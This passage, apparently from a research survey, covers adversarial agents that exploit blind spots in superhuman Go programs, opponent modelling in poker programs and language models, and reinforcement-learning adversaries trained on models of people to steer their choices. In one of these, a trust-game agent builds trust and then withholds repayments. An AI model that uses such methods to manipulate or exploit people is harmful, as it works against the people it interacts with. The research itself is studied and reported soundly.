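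- **Adversarial tree search.** When the adversary looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
- **A curriculum.** The adversary's network starts with random values and would lose every game to KataGo at full strength. It therefore starts against an early version, which is available because KataGo's developer publishes the program's whole training history. Once the adversary wins more than half its games, it moves on to a later version. After it reaches the final one, the researchers increase KataGo's search in stages, up to 131,072 visits per move for the strongest adversary.

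The change to the search does the most to turn a Go player into an exploiter. When it is the adversary's turn at a position *x* in the search, the search follows the move *c* with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

where V̄(*c*) is the average estimated result of the continuations explored so far after that move, π̂(*c*) is the probability that the adversary's own network gives the move, S counts how much the search has already explored from a position, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours promising moves that the search has barely explored. Ordinary search applies the mirror image of this rule on the opponent's turn, so it concentrates on the replies that are worst for the player doing the searching. Adversarial search instead draws the reply at random from the probabilities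 that KataGo's network gives.

Suppose a trap wins the game if KataGo overlooks it and loses if KataGo makes one obvious defensive move, which KataGo's network would choose only 5% of the time. Ordinary search concentrates on the defensive move and gives the trap almost no chance of winning. Adversarial search gives it a chance of about 95%. The adversary therefore learns something close to a best response to KataGo, which can be a terrible way to play against other opponents.

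This search predicts KataGo's moves as if KataGo played without searching, so it underestimates KataGo's strength when KataGo does search. Wang and colleagues also tried running KataGo's own search for every predicted reply, but that multiplies the computation by the size of KataGo's search. They used the faster version for their main results.

### The passing trick and the cyclic attack

The first adversary the researchers trained won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

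The adversary won by exploiting the rule that the game ends when both players pass in a row. It secures one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo is far ahead. Two human players would agree that the scattered stones were lost and remove them before counting. Under the computer rules in use, stones stay on the board until someone captures them, and KataGo gets no points for an area that still contains them. KataGo passes anyway, and the adversary then passes and wins. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, although it was one move away from losing by 86.

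KataGo would have won under human rules, but Wang and colleagues point out that it had trained under the rules they used and that they had turned off its optional settings for human-style play. The weakness was easy to remove. The trick no longer worked when KataGo used 32 visits of search, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games once the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early.

They then repeated the training against the repaired KataGo and got a different attack. The adversary places a small group of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it, forming a ring of connected stones. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that programs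 like KataGo struggle to judge whether a group that loops back on itself is safe, and such groups are very rare in normal play. According to the team's Go expert, even someone who had played for a few months might have found the moves to save the ring.

This cyclic attack also worked when KataGo used search. The adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. In 50-game matches, it won 82% against KataGo with a million visits per move and 72% with ten million. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The researchers also let KataGo search for a billion visits in each of five positions that it could still have won, taken from games it had lost, and it chose a losing move every time.

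Training the cyclic adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, and less than 2% as many games. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much computing power as KataGo, won 94% of its games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits.

### Why the adversary loses to a novice

Amateur Go ranks run from around 30 kyu for a complete beginner up to 1 kyu, and then into the dan ranks. Wang and colleagues let the public play the cyclic adversary for a month on KGS, an online Go server. It played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of around 17 kyu, which is novice level. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another, and beat the passing adversary by even more.

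The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and most amateurs beat the adversary. Game theorists call this circular ordering non-transitive, and rock-paper-scissors is the standard example. A rating that gives each player a single number can't describe it. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* had argued that in games like Go such circles become rarer as players get stronger, which would suggest that a player as strong as KataGo would rarely be part of one.

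Wang and colleagues looked for a circle of results in which their adversary program beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. An adversary that beat KataGo by being better at Go would also beat amateurs, so one that loses to them must be winning through KataGo's particular mistakes. This test is a substitute for comparing the adversary's results with those of an equilibrium strategy, which nobody can compute for full-sized Go.

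The adversary loses to amateurs largely because of how its attack works. To set up the trap, it gives KataGo most of the board, so it loses if the trap fails. A person can capture the small inner group before the ring is in danger, and may do so without noticing the trap. At one stage of its training, the adversary got better at beating later versions of KataGo and worse at beating a much earlier one. The team's Go expert suspects that the early version saved its stones by accident, because it made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do.

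Exploits didn't transfer reliably even between versions of KataGo. As the passing adversary trained against the latest version, its win rate against an older, weaker one fell to around 22%. The cyclic adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, although even that is remarkable for such a weak player.

The games against people had an important flaw as a test, because the adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model of those people would have helped much, given how poorly the attacks carried over between versions of KataGo. That seems right for an adversary that has already been trained. But nobody in this study trained an adversary from the start against an accurate model of a person, so the games don't show what would happen in that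 case.

### People learn the attack

Human players can also use the adversary's attack. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's game records and then played without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest bot available on KGS at the time. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a head start of three, five and then nine stones. A professional with nine extra stones would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

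Pelrine probably adapted the attack to other programs more easily than the adversary did because a person can learn the general idea. When the adversary played Leela Zero, it kept predicting KataGo's replies, while Pelrine could respond to Leela Zero's moves and play sensible Go on the rest of the board. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against several more programs, including FineArt and Sai. A participant in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* mentions a 5-kyu player, an ordinary club-level amateur, who reported success with the attack.

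### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, Wu began using positions from the cyclic attack to start about 0.08% of KataGo's training games. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the new version, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, with a slightly different cyclic attack.

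Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence more extensively, along with two others. The table gives the main results, with Wang and colleagues' measurements in the first three rows. The cost column gives the computing power used to train the attacker, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a percentage of the power used to train the program under attack. The original attack is listed at 10% rather than 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of the computing power used to train KataGo.

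| Program under attack | Visits per move | Type of attack | Attacker's relative cost | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, June 2022 | 10 million | Cyclic | 10% | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 13% | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | Cyclic | 13% | 27% |
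| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Cyclic | 9% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | Cyclic | 26% | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | Cyclic | 26% | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | Cyclic | 467% | 78% |

Wu kept adding positions as people found new variants, but each new attack worked despite the additions. In the non-cyclic "gift attack", KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, then can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier board position. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack. Another cyclic adversary, which forms a larger and longer ring, still won most of its games against the May 2024 version.

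For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. With a little search, the final KataGo beat nearly all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary, which it hadn't trained against, still won games against it. A separate adversary, trained without any of the intermediate versions, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence did make new attacks harder to find.

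The third defence replaced the type of neural network. KataGo's network is convolutional, meaning that it builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had proposed that this might be why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of the best human players and turned out to have the same weakness. (The attacker's cost looks enormous in the table only because the new program had trained briefly. Adapting the existing adversary to it took less computing power than training the program.)

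With the type of network largely ruled out, Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is a likely cause. An agent that plays only opponents who share its habits may never learn what happens in positions they all avoid. Brown and Sandholm suspected a similar weakness in the training of the Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 programs. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the methods behind poker and Stratego programs, or training against a varied population of opponents, might work better, but they didn't test these in Go.

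KataGo has kept training since then and remains very strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in Seoul with a head start of two stones. The second game was the first official win over KataGo by a professional, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026). Shin had lost the first game badly after an unexpected early move, according to *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026). He apparently won through ordinary play rather than a cyclic attack. Pelrine had beaten an earlier KataGo bot while giving it a nine-stone head start, so knowing that bot's blind spot mattered far more than the difference in skill between Pelrine and Shin.

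### What the method would need from a human victim

Wang and colleagues could freeze KataGo, copy it and query it without limit. None of this is possible with a person.

The cyclic adversary needed about a million games, and a person playing ten games a day would take more than 270 years to play that many. The search would be even harder to use against a person. Before each move, the adversary repeatedly queries KataGo's network for its reply in positions that may never occur, and a person can't answer hundreds of such queries per move. The adversary also couldn't practise on earlier, weaker versions of a skilled adult, because they are no longer available to play.

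People also adapt as they play. Tseng and colleagues note that it is easy to tell novices how to defend against the cyclic attack, whereas KataGo remained vulnerable after well over a year of training on examples of it. Someone who has lost one large ring of stones will probably watch for the next. Tseng and colleagues mention, as a possible future defence, programs that update while an attacker is still learning, roughly as a person does.

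In online Go, the program is usually closer to being the victim than the person is. Wang and colleagues point out that people can play the same bot many times and adjust their strategy while the bot stays the same. They add that people can study a copy of an open-source program like KataGo at home.

An attacker might not need unlimited access to one person if many people share the same weakness. Pelrine didn't need a million games against Leela Zero, because it shared a weakness that the adversary had already found in KataGo. But these Go programs had all learned in much the same way, and people's mistakes may vary more. A developer could also train the attacker against a frozen policy that imitates people, but the resulting exploit might work only on that policy's mistakes.

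## Poker programs that model an opponent's mistakes

The adversarial Go agents learned their exploits over about a million games against a frozen copy of the victim. A poker program facing a stranger has only the hands the two of them play. Pluribus ignored that record and played the same strategy against everyone, but researchers have also spent nearly thirty years on programs that use it. Most of these programs repeat some version of the following loop:

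1. **Observe.** Record what the opponent does, and the opponent's cards when a hand ends in a showdown.
2. **Estimate.** Turn the record into frequencies, such as how often the opponent calls a bet with a middling hand. Programs usually group similar situations so that the counts build up faster.
3. **Compare.** Look for frequencies that differ from those of an equilibrium strategy by more than chance would explain.
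4. **Respond.** Compute a counter-strategy that profits from the differences.
5. **Limit the risk.** Work out how much the counter-strategy could lose if the model is wrong or the opponent changes, and tone it down if that is too much.

### Estimating how somebody plays

The Computer Poker Research Group at the University of Alberta built many of the early programs, starting in the late 1990s. According to Murgoci and colleagues, these programs collected statistics about an opponent and passed them to hand-written rules or small neural networks. In 2005 Finnegan Southey and others at Alberta took a Bayesian approach. Their program starts with a set of possible opponents and a probability for each, then updates the probabilities after every hand.

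Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker considers two kinds of player 2 equally likely. One always calls a bet with the queen, and the other calls with it one time in three, as at equilibrium. Neither ever calls with the jack. When player 1 bets the king, player 2 holds the jack or the queen equally often, so the first kind calls half of these bets and the second kind calls a sixth. Each call triples the odds in favour of the first kind, and each fold multiplies them by 3/5. After three calls and three folds, the odds are 27 × 27/125, or about 5.8 to 1, so the probability that player 2 is the first kind is 85%.

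Six bets are enough here only because player 1 assumed just two possibilities. If the real opponent calls with the queen half the time, the calculation will still settle on one of those two. A Bayesian program learns quickly when its starting assumptions describe people well.

Folding causes a different problem, because a player who folds doesn't show their cards. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, proves that watching more hands doesn't fix this. If a program counts only the hands in which it saw the opponent's cards, its estimate of how often the opponent takes action *a* in situation *I* approaches

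$$\frac{P(R\mid I,a)}{P(R\mid I)}\;p(a\mid I)$$

where *p*(*a* | *I*) is the true frequency and *R* means that the hand reached a showdown. A fold never reaches one, so its estimated frequency goes to zero however often the opponent folds.

In Kuhn poker the program can correct for this with arithmetic. Say player 1 bets the king 60 times and player 2 calls 10 times, showing the queen each time. Player 2 must have held the queen in about 30 of those hands and so folded it about 20 times, although the showdowns alone would suggest that player 2 always calls with it. The correction works because every call in Kuhn poker leads to a showdown, whereas a player who calls in hold'em may fold on a later round. Guo's program therefore sometimes checks and calls to the end of a hand only to see the opponent's cards, and it does this only in ways that keep the worst-case loss within a set limit. Against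 a simulated opponent who folded too often on the last betting round, this raised the gain that the program could guarantee from 0.485 to 0.692, with a limit of a million hands.

### Restricted Nash responses

A program that plays the best response to its model takes a large risk, even if the model is nearly right. In Kuhn poker, a player 2 who calls with the queen 34% of the time is almost at equilibrium, but the best response is never to bluff, just as it is against someone who always calls. Near equilibrium, several actions earn almost the same, so a tiny difference in the model can switch the best response from one to another. Li and Huang saw this in Leduc hold'em, a six-card poker game with two betting rounds that researchers often use for testing. The best response to the opponent with the mildest mistakes was the most exploitable of the strategies they compared, and could lose 3.01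 chips a hand.

In 2007 Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling introduced a compromise called the restricted Nash response. The program solves a modified game in which the opponent has to follow the model with probability *p* and can play freely the rest of the time. In a two-player zero-sum game, this means choosing the strategy σ that maximises

$$p\,u(\sigma,\hat\sigma)+(1-p)\min_{\sigma'}u(\sigma,\sigma')$$

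where σ̂ is the model, σ′ is any strategy the free opponent might use and *u* is the program's average winnings. At *p* = 0 this gives an equilibrium strategy, and at *p* = 1 it gives the best response to the model. In between, the program departs from equilibrium only where the expected profit justifies the risk.

The Kuhn figures show how the compromise works. Let the model be a player 2 who always calls with the queen and otherwise plays equilibrium. If player 1 stops bluffing, player 1 averages +1/18 of a chip against the model and −1/9 against the worst opponent. Equilibrium play averages −1/18 against both. Dropping the bluffs is therefore better when

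$$\frac{p}{18}-\frac{1-p}{9}>-\frac{1}{18}$$

which simplifies to *p* > 1/3. Below that, player 1 keeps to equilibrium, and above it player 1 never bluffs.

A larger game has many such decisions, which switch at different values of *p*, so the trade-off is more gradual. Li and Huang measured it in Leduc hold'em, giving the program a perfect model of each opponent. Against an opponent who called far too much, the program with *p* = 0.5 earned 46% of the best response's gain over equilibrium play and was only 6% as exploitable as the best response. Against an opponent close to equilibrium, it could gain almost nothing at low risk.

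Li and Huang compared a restricted response with tossing a coin before each hand to choose between the best response and equilibrium. With the same model and *p* = 0.5, the coin toss had an exploitability of 2.04 chips a hand, and the restricted response only 0.15. The coin toss is more exploitable because the best response is just as exploitable as ever on the hands where the program uses it. A restricted response takes account of both the modelled opponent and a hostile one in every decision.

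### Gifts and safe exploitation

A restricted response can still average less than the value of the game. In 2015, Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm found that a program can exploit an opponent and still be certain of averaging at least that value if the opponent makes mistakes they call gifts, which are actions that lose value even against an equilibrium strategy. The program can then risk up to the amount it has already gained from gifts.

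Their method keeps a running credit *k*, which starts at zero. Before each hand, the program picks the most profitable strategy against its model from among those with an exploitability of at most *k*. Afterwards it updates the credit:

$$k_{t+1}=k_t+u(\sigma_t,a_t)-v^*$$

Here *u*(σₜ, *a*ₜ) is what the program's strategy earns on average against what the opponent did in hand *t*, and *v*\* is the value of the game. If the program couldn't see the opponent's cards, it assumes the worst case consistent with what it saw. The credit can never fall below zero, because no strategy the program is allowed to use can lose more than *k*. The credit is based on expected winnings rather than chips won, because the program can win chips through lucky cards even when the opponent makes no mistakes.

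In Kuhn poker, calling a bet with the jack is a gift to the other player. If an opponent always does this, player 1 gains an average of 1/6 of a chip per hand by playing an equilibrium strategy. Not bluffing risks at most 1/18 of a chip per hand, so the average gift from one hand covers the risk of three hands without bluffing. If the opponent also always calls with the queen, player 1 can safely stop bluffing and earn 2/9 of a chip per hand, compared with 1/9 from equilibrium play.

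Equilibrium play earns nothing extra from an opponent who calls too often with the queen, so this mistake isn't a gift. If the opponent makes no other mistake, player 1's credit stays at zero, and player 1 has to keep bluffing at the equilibrium rate. Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, so a safe player can't exploit even someone who always throws rock.

How much a safe program could win from people therefore depends on whether they make gifts or only choose reasonable actions at the wrong frequencies. In full-sized hold'em they clearly do make gifts, because nearly all of Libratus's profit came from them. A safe exploiter in Libratus's place would have gained about 0.147 big blinds a hand and could have used those winnings to cover possible losses from riskier strategies.

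### Results in small games

Li and Huang's own 2026 program sets a fixed limit on risk instead of waiting for gifts. It tracks 30 frequencies in the opponent's Leduc hold'em play and counts one as a mistake only when it can be confident that the frequency differs from equilibrium by more than 10 percentage points. Its model then assumes the smallest difference that fits the data. The program computes restricted responses for several values of *p*, calculates exactly how exploitable each one is, and plays only those that could lose at most 0.15 chips a hand.

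The program played 24 scripted opponents for 800 hands each. Twelve played an equilibrium strategy except for one or two blunders, such as folding the best possible hand. The other twelve deviated slightly from equilibrium at every decision. The table compares the program's gains over equilibrium play with those of other methods, in chips per hand during the last fifth of each match.

| Method | Average gain | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
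|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | 0 | 0 of 24 | – |
| Full best response, but only once test hands show a profit | +0.034 | 11 of 24 | not calculated |
| Coin toss between best response and equilibrium | +0.227 | 13 of 24 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with a risk limit | +0.209 | 13 of 24 | 0.15 |
| Best response with perfect knowledge of the opponent | +1.169 | 24 of 24 | 6.11 |

The program with the risk limit earned nearly as much as the coin toss and was less than a tenth as exploitable. But it won only about 18% of what a player with perfect knowledge could have, and it made no clear profit against 11 of the 24 opponents.

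The limit reduced losses in a test against an opponent that pretended to have a weakness and then switched to a best response. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand, compared with 1.25 without the limit. But the program's safety check requires going through the whole game, which is possible in Leduc hold'em but not in full-sized poker.

Murgoci and colleagues built AlphaExploitem, a neural network that takes the current hand and the record of all earlier hands in the session as input. It trained against past versions of itself and a set of scripted weak players, learning which responses earn the most after different kinds of history. It has no explicit model of the opponent and no performance guarantee.

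In Leduc hold'em, AlphaExploitem won about 1.0 big blinds a hand from the scripted players, while a similar program trained only by self-play won about 0.5. When Murgoci and colleagues hid the earlier hands from the trained network, its winnings fell from 1.10 to 0.54 against the players it had trained with, and from 1.16 to 0.52 against 12 new ones. Equilibrium play won less than AlphaExploitem did even without the earlier hands. So about half of AlphaExploitem's winnings came from adapting to the particular opponent, which meets the definition of targeted exploitation. AlphaExploitem also nearly broke even against an equilibrium strategy.

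*StratFormer* (Caen, 2026) reports a smaller gain for a program that first learns to recognise playing styles and then shifts from equilibrium play towards best responses. The program earned an average of 0.106 big blinds a hand more than equilibrium play in Leduc hold'em, and up to 0.821 more against very exploitable opponents.

Most of the opponents in these tests were fixed scripts, like the maniac and the nit in Kuhn poker, and none were people. In Leduc hold'em, AlphaExploitem's maniac bets or raises 95% of the time, and its "calling station" always calls. The 12 unfamiliar players were variations on similar scripts, such as a softer maniac and a looser nit. AlphaExploitem gained the most from the wildest of these players and won very little from the cautious ones. Real players rarely have such extreme habits, and they may change their play once a program starts to exploit them.

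### Why a few hundred hands reveal little

Li and Huang suggest that people, like their second group of opponents, tend to make mistakes that are spread thinly over many decisions. Such mistakes are much harder to detect than a single blunder. In one version of the test, the program found something to exploit in only 1 of the 12 opponents after 800 hands, 5 after 2,400 and 7 after 5,000.

To see why, take a player who folds to a bet on the last round 50% of the time, where a sound player would fold 40%. To estimate a frequency *f* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, a program needs about

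$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,f(1-f)}{m^2}$$

observations. With *f* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.1, this comes to 96 bets on the last round. If the program gets to make such a bet once every 20 hands, it will need about 1,900 hands. After 500 hands it will have made only 25 of these bets, for a margin of about 20 points either way. The player's true rate could then be anywhere from 30% to 70%, so the program can't tell whether to bluff more often or less.

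The formula also underestimates how many observations a program needs, because it covers only one frequency checked once. A program that checks many frequencies after every hand will soon find a difference that is due only to chance, unless it requires stronger evidence. With its stricter rules, Li and Huang's program needs around 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent does something 28% of the time instead of 10%. A program can miss even a huge mistake if the situation where it happens is rare. In a larger version of Leduc hold'em, three opponents made blunders that a best response would have exploited for at least 1.30 chips a hand, but the program won nothing from them in 800 hands.

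Luck makes it just as hard for researchers to tell whether a program's model helped. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a poker tournament between language models. The researchers dealt every set of cards twice to reduce the effect of luck, as in the Claudico match, but after 180,000 hands the winner's average was still uncertain by about 7 big blinds per 100 hands. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, so after 500 hands it would have been about 133, far more than the 14.7 by which Libratus beat professionals.

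Suppose modeling its opponents earns a program 5 big blinds per 100 hands more than equilibrium play would. To detect this, researchers would have to compare the program with and without the model. If luck affected results as much as it did in the tournament, they would need about 700,000 hands with each version. Statistical corrections like the one in the Pluribus match might reduce this to about 20,000. That is feasible, since Libratus played 120,000 hands, but most matches against people have been far shorter.

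### Polaris and the commercial bots

The best-known matches between people and a poker program that adapted to them took place in 2007 and 2008. The Alberta group's program, Polaris, played two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. It contained several ready-made strategies. According to the University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* site, Polaris was meant to work out which strategy was most effective and use it against its opponents. This simple form of opponent modelling needs less data than estimating dozens of frequencies, because the program only has to choose from a short list.

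In July 2007 Polaris played Phil Laak and Ali Eslami in Vancouver in four matches of 500 hands, again with every set of cards dealt twice. It lost narrowly, according to *Polaris 2.0 Defeats Stoxpoker Team in Man-Machine Poker Championship Rematch* (Harris, 2008). A year later an improved version played a team of professionals in Las Vegas. Over six matches of 500 hands, it won three, lost two and tied one, according to Guinness World Records' *First poker bot to beat human professionals in a live tournament*. *AI Beats Human Poker Champions* (Johnson, 2008) groups the results into four rounds, with two wins, one loss and one draw.

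Polaris could compete with professionals at this form of poker, but the results provide very little evidence about opponent modelling. Against equally good opponents, Polaris would still have had a 50% chance of winning at least three of the five decided matches. Even a clear win would not have shown how much of its success came from switching strategies and how much from the strategies themselves, some of which approximated equilibrium.

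Commercial bots have played people for money on a far larger scale. Chellel, Rudnitsky and Swarovskaya (2024) investigated Bot Farm Corporation, a Siberian group, in *The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker*. The group grew out of a circle of mathematically gifted students, and its software outplayed people online and made large profits. Bloomberg's *The Geniuses Who Invented the World's Best Poker Bots* (2024) dates the first of these very strong bots to about ten years earlier.

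These profits are good evidence that programs can beat ordinary online players, but not that they do so by tailoring their play to particular opponents. Online players are on average much weaker than the professionals who lost to Libratus, so a bot could earn a lot from their mistakes while playing the same sound strategy against everyone. Bot operators do have a better opportunity to model people than any researcher in this section, because someone who runs many accounts could combine thousands of hands against the same regular players, enough to measure their habits. Finding out whether the bots profit from doing this would require knowing how the software chooses its actions or comparing its winnings with and without the players' histories.

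### Language models at the poker table

General-purpose language models might shorten the learning process, because they have absorbed a lot of writing about how people play poker and can read a record of earlier hands as plain text. Li and Huang note that some language-model agents now play strong poker without special training or a program that computes equilibria. Several studies in 2026 tested whether such models can read their opponents and profit from it, but the opponents were language models or programs, not people.

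The *Game Arena* tournament gave the models nearly ideal conditions. Ten models from early 2026 or before played 900,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em in blocks of 100. Each model saw the full history of the block and both players' cards after every hand, even when a player folded. Each was told to play close to equilibrium and deviate only to exploit the opponent's tendencies.

GPT-5.2 won the most, at 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-5 mini lost 94.9, while a player who folded every hand would have lost at most 75. Against opponents this weak, a model could win a lot without adapting to anyone. Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, but it came third because its wins were large. It re-raised far more often than any other model, a style that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues say worked mainly by exploiting weaker opponents. But playing aggressively against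 everyone isn't opponent modelling. Hiding the history from the same models, as Murgoci and colleagues did with AlphaExploitem, would show how much of their winnings depended on adapting to opponents.

*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) tried to measure opponent reading directly, with seven models playing 1,000 hands at one table. Half of each model's opponent-reading score depends on how differently it plays against different opponents, and half on how specific its written comments about them are. The best model scored 0.46 out of 1. A model can score well without profiting from these differences, and Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips but did not have the highest score.

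Singla and colleagues also gave three of the models notes from an earlier tournament. The notes seemed to help GPT-5.4 by about 115 chips a session and to hurt Kimi K2 by about 109 and Claude by about 43. Each comparison covered only ten sessions of ten hands, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) studied what models write about each other. Three copies of Claude Sonnet played sessions of 100 hands, and in some sessions they could keep notes. With notes, they soon described one another as aggressive or passive, predicted each other's reactions and planned bluffs around those predictions. They did none of this without notes, which is less surprising given that the instructions in those sessions forbade them to write files.

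The descriptions weren't reliable. Lin and Hou checked 56 of them against how the opponent had played, and 55.4% pointed in the right direction, which is not distinguishable from chance in a sample that small. Stronger descriptions tended to be about opponents who differed more from the rest of the table. The copies that kept notes also departed more often from a standard tight and aggressive style, which Lin and Hou interpret as exploitation. But the change in play after a copy first labelled an opponent wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.26), and a departure based on a wrong label would lose money. There may also have been few real differences to find among three copies of one model.

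A model can read its opponent correctly and still fail to act on that reading. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap" in which a model's final action doesn't match its stated reasoning. The gap was smaller in larger models but didn't disappear.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for the cause inside three openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss families. The models played several games of hidden information, including a version of Kuhn poker with three players and 20 cards. Sobotka and colleagues trained simple statistical probes to estimate hidden facts, such as an opponent's card or strategy, from the models' internal activity. The probes were usually more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked.

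The models made poor use of this information. They would have earned more in about 95% of games if they had chosen the best action given the probes' estimates. Sobotka and colleagues also added these estimates to the prompt. The models' actions then followed the estimates more closely, but their winnings didn't consistently improve.

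## Agents trained against simulated people

A poker program that models one stranger at a time may need thousands of hands to find that person's mistakes. Developers can reduce this need by fitting a model to pooled data from hundreds of people. An agent can then practise against the model as often as needed, much as the Go researchers trained their agent against a frozen copy of KataGo. Some Diplomacy programs also rely on models of human play. An agent trained this way learns to exploit the simulated person's mistakes, so its success against real people depends on whether they make the same ones.

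### An adversary for human choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tried this with three simple tasks. Their method has two stages of training and then a test:

1. **Fit a model of people.** Volunteers do the task under ordinary conditions. A recurrent neural network, which keeps a running internal summary of what has happened so far, learns to predict each person's next choice.
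2. **Train the adversary.** The researchers freeze this network and let it stand in for a participant. A second program controls part of the task, such as which choices pay off. Through reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a numerical reward, it learns to push the simulated participant towards a goal.
3. **Test it on new people.** A new participant now makes the choices. The frozen network only follows along and updates its summary, which the adversary uses to decide what to do next.

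The adversary for the first task trained for up to 900,000 steps, far too many for practice with real people. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The researchers restricted each adversary so that it couldn't reach its goal trivially.

| Task | What the adversary controls | Goal | People behind the model | New participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
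| Two-option choice | Which of two squares would pay on each trial, with exactly 25 payouts for each square | Make people choose one particular square | 484 | 157 | People chose it 70% of the time |
| Go/no-go | When the rare "don't press" signals appear, with their number fixed | Cause errors | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with random timing |
| Trust game, selfish adversary | What share of the person's investment to return in each of 10 rounds | Earn as much as possible | 232 | 209 | Earned significantly more than random repayments did |
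| Trust game, fair adversary | The same | Make both sides' total earnings equal | 232 | 155 | Significantly smaller gap than with random repayments |

In the two-option task, the adversary usually began with a run of payouts for the target square. Once the person had settled on that square, the adversary used up the other square's payouts on trials when the person was unlikely to choose it. It also paid out on the target only some of the time, which saved payouts for later without weakening the person's preference much. If the simulated person usually returned after trying the other square once, the adversary placed a payout there right after each visit, when the person wouldn't see it.

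This shows that the adversary can steer people, but not that it profits from their mistakes. Choosing the same square on all 100 trials would earn 25 payouts, whichever square it was, so preferring the target square wasn't itself a mistake.

In the go/no-go task, people press the space bar for a common signal and hold back for a rare one, which makes up 10% of the 350 trials. This adversary received no information about the person doing the task, so it had to find one timing that worked on people in general. The people whose data trained the model had made more errors on the rare signals later in the task. The adversary therefore placed more of these signals towards the end, but still spread them out because a cluster would have made people more alert. This added about two errors per person.

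The trust game comes closest to exploitation in the ordinary sense. In each round, the person receives 20 units and can invest any part of them. The experimenter triples the investment and passes it to the adversary, which can return any part of it. If the person invests 10, the adversary receives 30, and if it returns 10, both end up with 20. The selfish adversary made high repayments at first to gain the person's trust, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If the person invested very little early on, the adversary returned up to 75% to encourage a larger investment.

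Dezfouli and colleagues compared this adversary with random repayments and with the fair adversary. A trustee that never repays anything would have been a better baseline for targeted exploitation, because a purely selfish player repays nothing at equilibrium when the last round is known. People would probably have stopped investing with such a trustee soon, but the experiment doesn't show how much it would have earned before then.

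### What happens with the wrong model

The adversaries did somewhat worse with people than in simulation. In the two-option task, simulated people chose the target 76.4% of the time, and real people chose it 70% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people who supplied the data may have differed from those tested.

A much larger mismatch removed most of the effect. The researchers had also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option. It got a real Q-learner to choose the target 73.4% of the time. They then swapped the two adversaries in simulation. The one trained on Q-learning got the simulated people to choose the target only 58.1% of the time, and the one trained on simulated people got a model of the Q-learner to choose it 55.2% of the time. Since 50% means no influence, the first adversary lost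 about 65% of its effect and the second about 80%, even though Q-learners and the simulated people both learn from rewards.

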